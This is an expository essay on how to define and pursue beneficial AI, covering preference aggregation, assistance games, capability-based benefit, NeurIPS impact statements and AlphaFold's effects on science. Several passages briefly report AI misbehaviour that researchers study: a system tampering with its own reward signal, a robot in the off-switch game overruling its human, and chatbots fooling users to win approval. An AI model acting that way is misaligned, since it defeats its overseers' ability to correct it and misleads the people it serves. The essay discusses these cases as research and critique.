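The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support adding. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the machine's, obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. If people also agree about the probabilities, the machine's utility must be a weighted sum:

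*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

The theorem does not fix the weights, and the result depends on them. If the user counts twice as much as each neighbour, the sum is 20 − 16 = +4 and the robot goes ahead. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining that one might turn out to be anyone. Tan and colleagues reply that people's preferences may be incomplete, and that comparing one person's gain with another's loss already requires a moral judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the human in the off-switch game could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race, but this assumes that someone has already solved the problem of how to weigh people's preferences against each other.

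Adding up answers can also go wrong in practice. If most of the people who label training data don't notice demeaning language about a minority, a majority vote will teach the system to accept it. Tan and colleagues suggest giving the people the harm would affect more weight, or in some cases a veto, as when copyright holders object to a system that copies their stories. They also doubt that any developer would build a machine that served everybody equally, since developers answer to investors and governments.

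Roff argues that people who use the word "beneficial" for AI adopt utilitarianism without noticing. They are judging AI by its consequences, and calling it ethical on those grounds commits them to the greatest good for the greatest number. Roff finds the same theory in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. The system chooses each action to get as much reward as possible over time, just as a utilitarian seeks to maximize pleasure. On this view, some problems in AI safety are old objections to utilitarianism. For example, a system that tampers with its own reward signal resembles a person who gives up real life for a machine that supplies pleasant experiences.

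The first half of the argument works only against people who treat benefit as the sole test. Someone can want AI to benefit people and still refuse to break promises or violate rights to achieve that. The second half depends on a loose analogy. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare impartially, but a chess program trained by reward only maximises its wins. Roff replies that the "utility" of economists and computer scientists descends from the moral philosophers' idea. That is historically true, but it doesn't show that people who use the mathematics accept utilitarian ethics.

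Roff's charge fits Russell's proposal much better, because satisfying preferences is the machine's only aim. With one user, this means serving that person loyally, but with many users weighted equally, it is preference utilitarianism. The assistance game addresses Roff's worry about tampering, at least in theory, because the robot treats an approving click as evidence of what the human wants and would gain nothing by forging it. Roff's own suggestions include fixed constraints, a value such as fairness that overrides the others, and systems that can register that they have had enough reward. All would limit how far the machine pursues its total.

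### Benefit as greater freedom

London and Heidari developed their alternative in *Beneficent Intelligence*, building on the capability approach. They start with a person's resources, *x*, which include money, information and any AI system the person could buy. What someone can do with these depends on personal characteristics, *c*, such as eyesight, and on social conditions, *s*, such as whether a bus runs to the library. A way of using the resources, *f*, turns all this into a set of things the person does and is:

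*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Each *b* that the person could reach is an option, and all the options, *Q*, make up the person's freedom. Because some options are miserable, London and Heidari define real freedom, *Q*\*, as only those that keep the person above a minimum on every basic capability. They take these capabilities from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose list of ten includes bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment.

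The last part of the model is the life plan. The model scores each option separately on each of a person's goals and does not add the scores. Suppose a woman cares about her career and her family, and her three options score (8, 3), (5, 6) and (4, 5). The third is worse than the second on both goals, so she has no reason to choose it. The first two are her best available life plans, and the model does not rank them because the choice between them is hers.

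A product gives a weak benefit if it improves her options only by the standard of passing or trivial preferences. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that plays music without the user having to pick up a phone. A meaningful benefit improves either her real freedom or her best life plans. A tool that let her reach (8, 5) would qualify, because that option is better than (8, 3) for family and no worse for her career. A tool that added (6, 5) is harder to classify. She might well choose that option as a compromise, and London and Heidari write that a new way of carrying out a life plan counts. But (6, 5) does not satisfy their formula, which requires a new option to be better than an old one on some goal and no worse on any other.

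The model also sets limits that adding up preferences does not guarantee. An interaction is wrong, however much it benefits others, if it leaves someone with no option above the minimum or takes away a best life plan without providing one at least as good. For example, if filtering disturbing text left a worker with no way to live above the minimum, cleaner products for millions of users would not justify it.

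Someone still has to choose the basic capabilities and set the minimum for each, so the model can be accused of paternalism, just as objective list theories can. It also does little to help a funder choose between two groups that are both above the minimum. London and Heidari warn against programming their criteria into a machine, because they intend the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers.

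### One assistant under both definitions

London and Heidari describe an AI system that helps an older person with a failing memory to plan meals, shop and cook. Suppose the system can also order dinner. For one man, an ordered dinner is worth 7 units, a dinner he cooks with help is worth 5, and the sandwich he could manage alone is worth 3. He has thought it over and orders dinner every night.

In an assistance game, the system should order dinner, which leaves him 4 units better off each evening. The developer could remove the cooking help without making him worse off, because he never uses it. In the capability model, benefit depends on the options he has before he chooses. If the minimum includes being able to prepare his own food, the cooking help may lift him above it. Removing it would then take away a meaningful benefit, even though he would eat the same dinner.

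Someone who measures benefit by preferences can explain part of the difference as insurance. If deliveries fail one evening in twenty, the cooking help is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units an evening. But London and Heidari would value the option even if deliveries never failed. Data about the man's evenings wouldn't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether a freedom is good for someone who has considered it and doesn't want to use it.

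The smart speaker, by contrast, is plainly beneficial by Russell's definition because it satisfies a preference every day, but London and Heidari would usually call the benefit weak.

The two definitions also differ over when to overrule someone. London and Heidari allow it when the person is missing some fact, the helper knows what the person would choose if informed, there is no time to explain, and the means are proportionate. Their example is pulling a friend off a train going the wrong way. The robot in the off-switch game may overrule the human whenever it estimates that it is less likely to be wrong, even if it has time to explain.

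Russell's definition is more useful for deciding what a machine should do next, because it gives the machine a quantity to maximise. London and Heidari's better suits reviewing a product before release, when a developer can ask what users will no longer be able to do.

### How far assistance games work in practice

Until recently researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals, because the robot has to plan while uncertain about the human's aim and the computation required grows very quickly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to building houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house. The human and the assistant both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

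A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from planning. Their system, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal and the human's next moves, and uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated human, it built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

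They also tested it with real people, who each built the same house alone and with different assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1, an expert human helper 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate an expert 1.7. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest. This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from behaviour, but little evidence about whether satisfying preferences benefits people, because the experimenters gave each participant a goal that was fixed, harmless and easy to score.

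Learning from behaviour does not guarantee that people can correct the machine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot that helps to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A requires a block at the side, while shape B allows one at the side or on top. A robot that assumes people simply work on the task treats a side block as twice as likely under A as under B. If it initially gave A a 20% probability, seeing a side block raises this only to 33%, so it goes on to build B. A block on top would also point to B, so a person who wants A has no move that would correct the robot.

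Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solved this with a robot programmed to assume that people choose informative moves. Someone who wanted B would have placed a block on top to show it, so the robot infers from a side block that the person wants A. They proved that the method is optimal for a special class of games in which one move can reveal the goal. Assistance games in general still take too much computation for a robot to solve exactly while it works.

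*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, presents the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. Over time, the average reward approaches or exceeds 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. The 63% is a minimum for the hardest cases, and an assistant may do much better in ordinary ones.

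The guarantee holds only if the human, like the assistant, follows a particular algorithm and the assistant sees the reward after every round. Preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as the reader's would with the manipulative news assistant.

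Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed training chatbots with assistance games instead of the usual method, which trains them on people's approval of single answers. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would have a reason to ask questions and less to gain from fooling the user.

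Other researchers have tried training for something closer to London and Heidari's idea. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant rewarded during training for increasing what the programmer can do next, without assuming what the programmer wants. The assistant should write the routine parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The method needed no human feedback, but it does not set a minimum for basic capabilities or account for a person's life plan, so it could train an assistant to give people more power over things that do not matter to them.

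## What happened when a conference asked authors to state their impact on society

A simpler way to find out whether a project will benefit people is to ask its researchers. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious in machine learning, began requiring authors to describe how each paper might affect society. People who signed the Asilomar Principles had accepted a goal for the whole field, but NeurIPS authors had to consider whether their own work would benefit people.

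### The 2020 rule

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), by Carina Prunkl and colleagues, quotes the organisers' reasons. Because machine learning increasingly influenced society, the organisers wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products. The computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2018.

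NeurIPS (2020) told authors that the new section was compulsory but did not count towards the eight-page limit. It suggested that they describe the possible benefits of their work, the possible harms, and what might happen if the system failed. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a particular application, could write that the section did not apply. NeurIPS gave them a sentence to use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

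NeurIPS did not define a positive impact or specify who should benefit. An author could count faster training for other researchers as a benefit, and some wrote only about effects on their own technical field.

Reviewers checked whether authors had adequately addressed their work's impact on society, but they could not reject a paper over the impact section alone. They could also flag ethical concerns, and NeurIPS sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. In practice, the conference set a loose limit on harmful research but did not make human benefit an aim, since a paper that would help nobody could still pass.

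### What the authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted that year. They treated anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones individually. They concluded that 185 authors or teams, about 10%, had opted out. Depending on how ambiguous statements are classified, the figure ranges from 7% to 11%.

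How much authors wrote depended heavily on their subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

The average statement had 169 words. The shortest had two ("Not applicable"). The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks, and it covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Statements in computer vision papers were no longer than average, at 166 words, although people can use computer vision for surveillance. The word "surveillance" appeared only 79 times in the 1,898 statements, so at least 95% of them did not contain it.

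Ashurst and colleagues compared benefits with harms by counting synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in the statements. About 90% of statements contained a synonym of "positive", with an average of 4.6 per statement, and 80% contained a synonym of "negative", with an average of 3.6. They call this a crude measure. An author could describe a benefit, such as a method that helps doctors, without using any of the listed words, so the true imbalance could be larger.

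Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) closely read a sample of 300 statements, looking at whether authors described good or bad effects, how specific and certain they were, and which areas of life they mentioned. As Ashurst and colleagues summarise the results, 24% of the statements discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. The last figure is low for a technology that many people expect to replace workers. Some authors left out harms, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only briefly.

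Many statements were also vague. One team wrote that its method "brings risk" without explaining what the risk was. Ashurst and colleagues did not count how often authors named the people their work would affect, but they did count words. "Users" appeared 224 times and "people" 206 times, so at most 12% of statements contained "users" and at most 11% contained "people". Authors may have named more specific groups instead, such as patients, drivers or minorities.

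Two-thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution, while ten had an author in South America and three had one in Africa. An author in California can notice a harm to people in Kenya, but is less likely to know what those people would consider a benefit.

### From a section to a checklist

The organisers of the 2021 conference dropped the compulsory section after surveying authors, who wanted more guidance about responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Authors instead filled in a checklist, which included a question about whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), a study of 231 statements from that year, notes that NeurIPS also issued ethics guidelines and could reject papers on ethical grounds.

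The change gave authors a reason to write less. In 2020 the impact statement didn't count towards the page limit, but from 2021 it did. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use that page for another experiment instead.

The rule for 2026 is similar. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they need no separate section but should still consider potential harms, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper. They must also complete the checklist in the template that NeurIPS (2026) provides, or the conference will reject the paper without review. It works as follows:

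- One of the 16 questions is whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts".
- Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and give a reason in one or two sentences. NeurIPS publishes the answers with the paper.
- Answering no or not applicable is not generally a reason for rejection.
- Authors of foundational work need to mention a harm only if there is a direct path to it. Someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a better general method for training neural networks need not.
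- Authors should consider harms from a system that works correctly, from one that gives wrong results, and from deliberate misuse.

Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. NeurIPS (2026) recruited volunteers for these reviews, each reading up to five papers. The volunteers can comment on a paper but not reject it. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science. The conference's code of ethics rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

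Two recent papers show how little the checklist can require in practice. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for research on AI agents, answers yes to the question about positive and negative impacts. Its justification lists three benefits, all to people who read or do such research, and no harms. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) says in one line that the work has no obvious or direct links to potential harms. This second answer may be accurate, and two papers cannot show how common such answers are.

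NeurIPS has since given real-world usefulness a small role in judging papers. In 2026, authors could label a paper "use-inspired" if its main contribution came from the effect of new methods, tasks or measures in a real use case, and reviewers would take this into account. The label is optional, and a useful tool for advertisers might qualify as easily as one for hospitals.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) introduced a compulsory impact statement. According to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), ICML also offered a ready-made text for authors who felt they had little to say. The text, which authors can paste into almost any paper, states that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, none of which the authors feel they must single out.

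### What influential papers valued before the rule

Impact statements show what researchers write about society when they have to. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what researchers chose to write before this was required. They analyzed the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose influential papers because other researchers imitate them, so the results do not describe the average paper.

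Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and annotated more than 3,500 sentences. They recorded every quality that a sentence presented as desirable, starting with a list of ethical principles and adding new values as they found them. They also rated how well each paper connected its project to a need in society and how fully it discussed possible harms.

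Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need. Another 17 mentioned one without explaining how the project would meet it, 11 gave some explanation, and 4 made a rigorous case. One paper discussed harms, one mentioned them in passing, and 98 did neither.

The most common values were these:

- performance, in 96% of papers
- generalisation, or working well on new data and tasks, in 89%
- building on past work, in 88%
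- quantitative evidence, in 85%
- efficiency, in 84%
- novelty, in 77%

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Birhane and colleagues had two people annotate 40% of the papers separately to check consistency. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.60 for needs in society, 0.79 for harms, and 0.45 for which values a paper contained. The exact percentages for values are therefore less reliable than the finding that hardly any papers mentioned harm.

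Birhane and colleagues also argue that values such as performance and efficiency are less neutral than they look, and that researchers apply them in ways that concentrate power. To illustrate the point about performance, suppose one speech recogniser is right for 98% of 900 people with a common accent and 60% of 100 people with a rare one, for an overall accuracy of 94.2%. A second recogniser that is right for 94% of the first group and 90% of the second has an overall accuracy of 93.6%. A researcher who reports only the average would call the first better, although it fails four in ten people with the rare accent.

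They found that researchers usually valued efficiency because it allowed larger models or datasets, and seldom because it would help people with few resources. Over the same decade, the share of these papers with an author at a company rose from 24% to 55%. Both findings fit the claim about power, but a study of what papers say cannot establish who gained from the research. A method may later have helped many people even if its paper justified it only by its accuracy, and a moving introduction doesn't show that a method helped anyone.

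All 100 papers are at least seven years old and predate the NeurIPS rule and the spread of chatbots. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on papers from 2023 to 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They too found that researchers in AI fields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty. Seven of the ten values became more prominent in AI abstracts over the decade.

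That increase may mean only that authors became better at advertising their work. Abstracts also leave little room for discussing harm. Birhane and colleagues tested automatic methods and found that these favoured obvious values and missed those expressed more subtly. Jiang and colleagues consider their word lists reasonably accurate on hand-labelled sentences.

### Whether researchers can foresee their impact

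Critics of impact statements argue that long-term effects are too hard to predict, that social effects are outside the expertise of machine learning researchers, and that the requirement is only bureaucracy. Someone who finds a faster way to train neural networks, for example, knows no more than anyone else about which of its possible uses, such as cancer screening, advertising or guiding missiles, will matter most. Their impact statement would probably fit every other paper on the subject, which is what critics mean when they call these statements boilerplate.

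The 2020 statements partly support this. About a quarter of theory papers had no real statement, but the other theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they did not have to. This suggests that most could think of some effect, but their statements were short and do not show that they could foresee what their work would lead to. NeurIPS has in effect accepted the argument for general methods, since it excuses their authors from listing remote harms.

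The argument is much weaker when a use is obvious. Birhane and colleagues found influential papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video, none of which mentioned surveillance or deepfakes, although other researchers had already studied both. GPT-3 had no single application either, but the paper introducing it discussed several kinds of harm in detail. Some members of the team worked mainly on that analysis, and many academics don't have such help.

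The argument also counts against claims of benefit. A researcher who cannot foresee any harm from a new training method cannot foresee its good effects either, and so cannot aim at human benefit by choosing to work on it. A critic can consistently reply that research as a whole tends to help people even though nobody can predict the effect of a single paper. That position would justify funding the field broadly, but not promising in an introduction that a particular paper will help patients.

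*Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) points out that many papers on responsible AI do not discuss their own possible harms, and that conferences in that field had not enforced a requirement to do so. The researchers who write these papers study the social effects of technology, so lack of expertise does not explain every omission. They may assume that research with good intentions has good results.

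Defenders of impact statements hope that writing them regularly will make researchers notice problems earlier, and that a written statement will give reviewers something to question, even if its predictions turn out to be wrong. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms, but an author who expects a hostile reviewer may still feel safer writing very little. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the 2020 process gave authors few reasons to do more than the minimum.

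### Whether the rule changed research

The rule clearly changed what people wrote. Only 2% of the influential papers from before 2020 mentioned possible harms, while 80% of the 2020 statements contained a synonym of "negative". The two studies used different samples and measures, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

There is much less evidence that researchers did anything differently. The best evidence is that, of the 13 papers sent to the ethics advisers, four did not appear at the conference and some others had to remove a dataset. Prunkl and colleagues do not separate the papers that removed data from those that only rewrote their impact section, so the number that changed the research itself could be small. These changes also may not be due to the impact statements, because reviewers' concerns sent the papers to the advisers, and NeurIPS could have held an ethics review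 without asking everyone for a statement.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, found that about 84% of respondents wrote the statement with their co-authors and no outside help. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. Some respondents who supported the rule said that thinking about the subject was the most valuable part. That is encouraging, but Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether their respondents were typical of NeurIPS authors, and people can value the reflection without changing their plans.

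Impact statements are unlikely to change researchers' plans because authors usually write them just before submission, after they have chosen the problem, collected the data and trained the model. In *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported impact statements but warned that they could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived work. The institute wanted researchers to assess a project's effects before starting it.

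*That's important, but...* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their work. The interviewees generally thought it was important to consider such consequences but rarely did so, mainly because they had no formal process for it and were under pressure to publish quickly. Interviews with 20 people from various branches of computer science cannot show whether the NeurIPS rule failed, but they suggest that researchers can sincerely support the idea and still not act on it.

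NeurIPS already runs randomised trials of its reviewing process, so it could test the effect of impact questions by giving some authors more demanding ones and comparing how many in each group remove a dataset or add safeguards before publication. That would detect only changes made late in a project. A funder could test whether thinking about society affects which projects people choose by asking a random half of its applicants to assess the likely benefits and harms before they settle on a proposal, then comparing what the two groups decide to study.

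## AlphaFold and the choice of a research problem for its benefits

NeurIPS authors usually wrote about their work's effects on society after finishing it. A laboratory that aims to benefit people has to consider those effects earlier, when it chooses a problem. Google DeepMind's leaders have presented AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as research chosen for its benefits. Scientists have used its predictions since 2021, long enough for economists to measure some of the results.

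### The protein folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) explains that biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists therefore had sequences for hundreds of millions of proteins but shapes for less than 0.1% of them.

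The protein folding problem is to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. A computer cannot try every possible shape. By a classic estimate, a small protein of 100 amino acids could have about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Checking 10¹³ of them a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones in other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together from species to species, they probably sit close together in the folded protein, and this rules out most shapes.

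Researchers test systems that predict protein structures in a competition called CASP, in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place, and the assessors treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely passed 40. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

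### Why DeepMind chose it

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold 2. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he listed three features of a suitable problem for AI: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator. None of these concerns human benefit, and the board game Go, which DeepMind had worked on earlier, has all three.

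The criteria identify problems that AI can probably solve, so DeepMind needed some other reason to choose proteins over another game. Hassabis called folding a "50-year grand challenge in biology", and pharmaphorum's *Google's DeepMind puts human proteome online for free* quotes him as saying that the company had always meant to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, gives a more practical reason in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. He says DeepMind wanted a problem "where they could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way".

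These reasons are compatible, and a clean test helps anyone who cares about benefit because it makes it harder for a laboratory to fool itself. But the CASP score measures accuracy, and whether accurate structures help anyone depends on who can get them and how they use them.

### What open release added

In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and put 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins, in a free database. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins. According to pharmaphorum, Hassabis made the database free so that AlphaFold would have the greatest possible scientific and societal impact.

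If DeepMind had sold access to the AlphaFold database, large drug companies could have paid, but a laboratory studying a disease of poor countries might not have been able to. Researchers on neglected diseases were among the early users. EMBL, the European laboratory that hosts the database, reports that more than three million people in over 190 countries have used it to look up proteins, though this figure doesn't measure how many people's lives improved.

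Scientific American reports friction inside Google because AlphaFold brought prestige but little direct revenue. Because openness had this cost, it is better evidence of commitment than signing a set of principles, which costs nothing. DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3 in 2024, when it made the trained model available only for academic research.

People with bad intentions can also use a free tool like AlphaFold. TIME describes how researchers at a drug company made small changes to their own software and found that it proposed molecules like the nerve agent VX. DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in bioethics and security before the release, and Hassabis said they had found that the benefits far outweighed the risks. DeepMind also left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons, even though some researchers could have used them to study treatments.

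### From structures to patients

A predicted structure does nothing for a patient by itself. Hill and Stein describe four steps between a protein and a medicine:

1. Biologists establish that the protein plays a part in a disease.
2. Chemists look for small molecules that bind to it, and improve the best ones.
3. Researchers check how the body handles the drug and whether it is toxic, mostly in animals.
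4. Doctors test it in people.

Structures help mainly with the first two steps. In 1989, biologists first reported the structure of an enzyme that HIV needs to replicate, and chemists designed molecules to fit it. Regulators approved the first resulting drug, saquinavir, in 1995, after hurrying because of the AIDS epidemic. The process more often takes 10 to 15 years, so a drug that began with one of AlphaFold's 2021 predictions would be early if it reached patients before 2031.

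AlphaFold has already helped biologists find out what proteins do. For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that zebrafish eggs need a protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold helped Pauli's team propose that it binds to a group of three joined sperm proteins, one of which had no known role in reproduction. The team then confirmed this by experiment.

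To estimate what would have happened without AlphaFold, Hill and Stein compared two groups of proteins in a database of about 570,000. About 8% already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little. AlphaFold gave the rest their first structure. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before 2021. Afterwards, research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to those with experimental structures, and by 35 to 40% by 2024.

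These figures measure a shift in which proteins biologists study, and total research may not have increased. Suppose biologists publish 1,000 papers a year on proteins with solved structures and 1,000 on those with newly predicted ones, then move 100 papers from the first group to the second. The counts become 900 and 1,100, a 22% rise in the second group relative to the first, but the total remains 2,000. The shift may still be valuable, because biologists had neglected many proteins that could matter in disease.

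Hill and Stein found no similar rise in the next step, in which chemists test whether possible drugs bind to a protein. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. But the result fits their explanation that a structure alone is not enough to start looking for a drug, because biologists must first learn what the protein does.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, looked at a wider range of outcomes for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy. They followed citations of AlphaFold 2 through 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. They compared work that built on AlphaFold with ordinary structural biology and with work that built on other recent advances, some of which used AI. They also matched researchers who had similar records beforehand. Compared with ordinary structural biology,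 their main results were:

| Outcome | Papers building on AlphaFold 2 | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers published | Not applicable | 2.5% more | 5.1% more |
| Citations received | 28.9% more | 8% more | 10.4% more |
| Work related to disease | No more likely | 9.3% more likely | 5.0% more likely |
| Citations in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No clear difference | No clear difference |

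Other recent advances often had similar effects, so some of the gains may come from using any good new method. The increase for clinical articles is more distinctive, at about double that for other AI methods. These articles report studies of patients or their samples, but a citation in one doesn't show that anyone's health improved.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures. Yet Hill and Stein found that the field as a whole produced them at almost the same rate as before. AlphaFold's predictions did make some experiments easier by giving researchers a starting point for interpreting their data. But much of the gap between users and non-users probably exists because productive researchers adopted AlphaFold sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they cannot rule this out. Google DeepMind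 supported their study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of the method and report.

Both studies estimate the effect of having AlphaFold, which is larger than the effect of DeepMind's decision to build it. AlphaFold built on other groups' work, and several groups have since made their own versions. DeepMind can therefore take credit for solving the problem sooner than others would have. It may have been many years sooner, given how slowly the CASP scores had risen, but nobody can observe when someone else would have succeeded.

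Drugs from Isomorphic Labs, the company that Alphabet set up to design drugs using AlphaFold's successors, have not yet reached patients. In July 2025 its president told Fortune that it was getting ready to test drugs in people (Nolan, 2025). Sixteen months later, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good results before human testing and said its first programmes were still moving "towards clinical trials".

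### Rentosertib and the time that trials take

Rentosertib, a drug from a different AI system, has got further. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target and to design a molecule against it. According to AJMC, a medical journal's news site, the company took 18 months to find the molecule and 30 months to go from starting the search for a target to finishing the first human safety tests.

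The next trial enrolled 71 patients. Doctors gave 17 a placebo and divided the other 54 equally among three doses. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that, after 12 weeks, patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether they will live longer.

Insilico Medicine announced in July 2026 that it was starting Phase 3 of rentosertib, the large trials that regulators usually want before approval. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures suggesting that this phase takes one to four years, not counting the agency's review, and that 25 to 30% of drugs move on from it. Rentosertib's earlier results are a better guide to its chances than this average, but its benefit to patients is still uncertain. According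 to the tracker, no drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026.

Faster discovery has a limited effect on how soon patients benefit, because the later steps still take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and eight to test. Cutting the search to one year shortens the whole process from twelve years to nine, or by 25%. Even an instant search would leave eight years of testing. A funder who wanted patients to benefit soon might do more good by paying for faster trials than for better predictions. AI could also speed up trials, for example by finding suitable patients.

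### Three rules for choosing research

DeepMind's choice of protein folding fits the rule that researchers should work on problems people need solved. The rule is attractive mainly because the need exists before the research starts. Patients with lung disease can explain what would help them, and a funder can check later whether they got it. A researcher who follows this rule doesn't have to predict the whole future of AI.

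However, AI may be poorly suited to the problems people most need to solve. Protein folding had a precise goal and decades of public data, which loneliness and poverty lack. Laboratories that look for needs they can meet may keep choosing problems with good data, even when other problems matter more. AlphaFold helped scientists study less familiar proteins, but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could not rule out that AI draws science as a whole towards problems that suit it.

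Other researchers would rather advance general capability, because it helps with everything. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis called artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental tasks) "the ultimate general-purpose tool". Suppose a specialised system makes one field of science 50% more productive, while a general one makes 20 equally valuable fields 5% more productive. The general system does twice as much good, and its developers don't have to guess which field will matter most.

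Research on a board game can eventually help people. Hassabis described Go as a stepping stone, and the approach used for it, learning a model to guide a search, turned out to suit many scientific problems. But general progress in AI was not enough for AlphaFold 2, which also needed a new design with knowledge of evolution and physics built in.

The problem with this rule is that general capability also helps people who want to do harm and can increase risks that no one intends. Like the first Asilomar principle, the rule also excludes very little, because a laboratory can always point to future cures, and no result in the next few years would disprove that claim.

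A more cautious rule is to reduce the worst risks first. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is an agenda for researchers concerned that AI might cause human extinction. It focuses on AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that nobody could stop. People can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air and food, so many such transformations would kill everyone. Its 29 research directions include ways for people to understand AI systems, shut them down and oversee them jointly.

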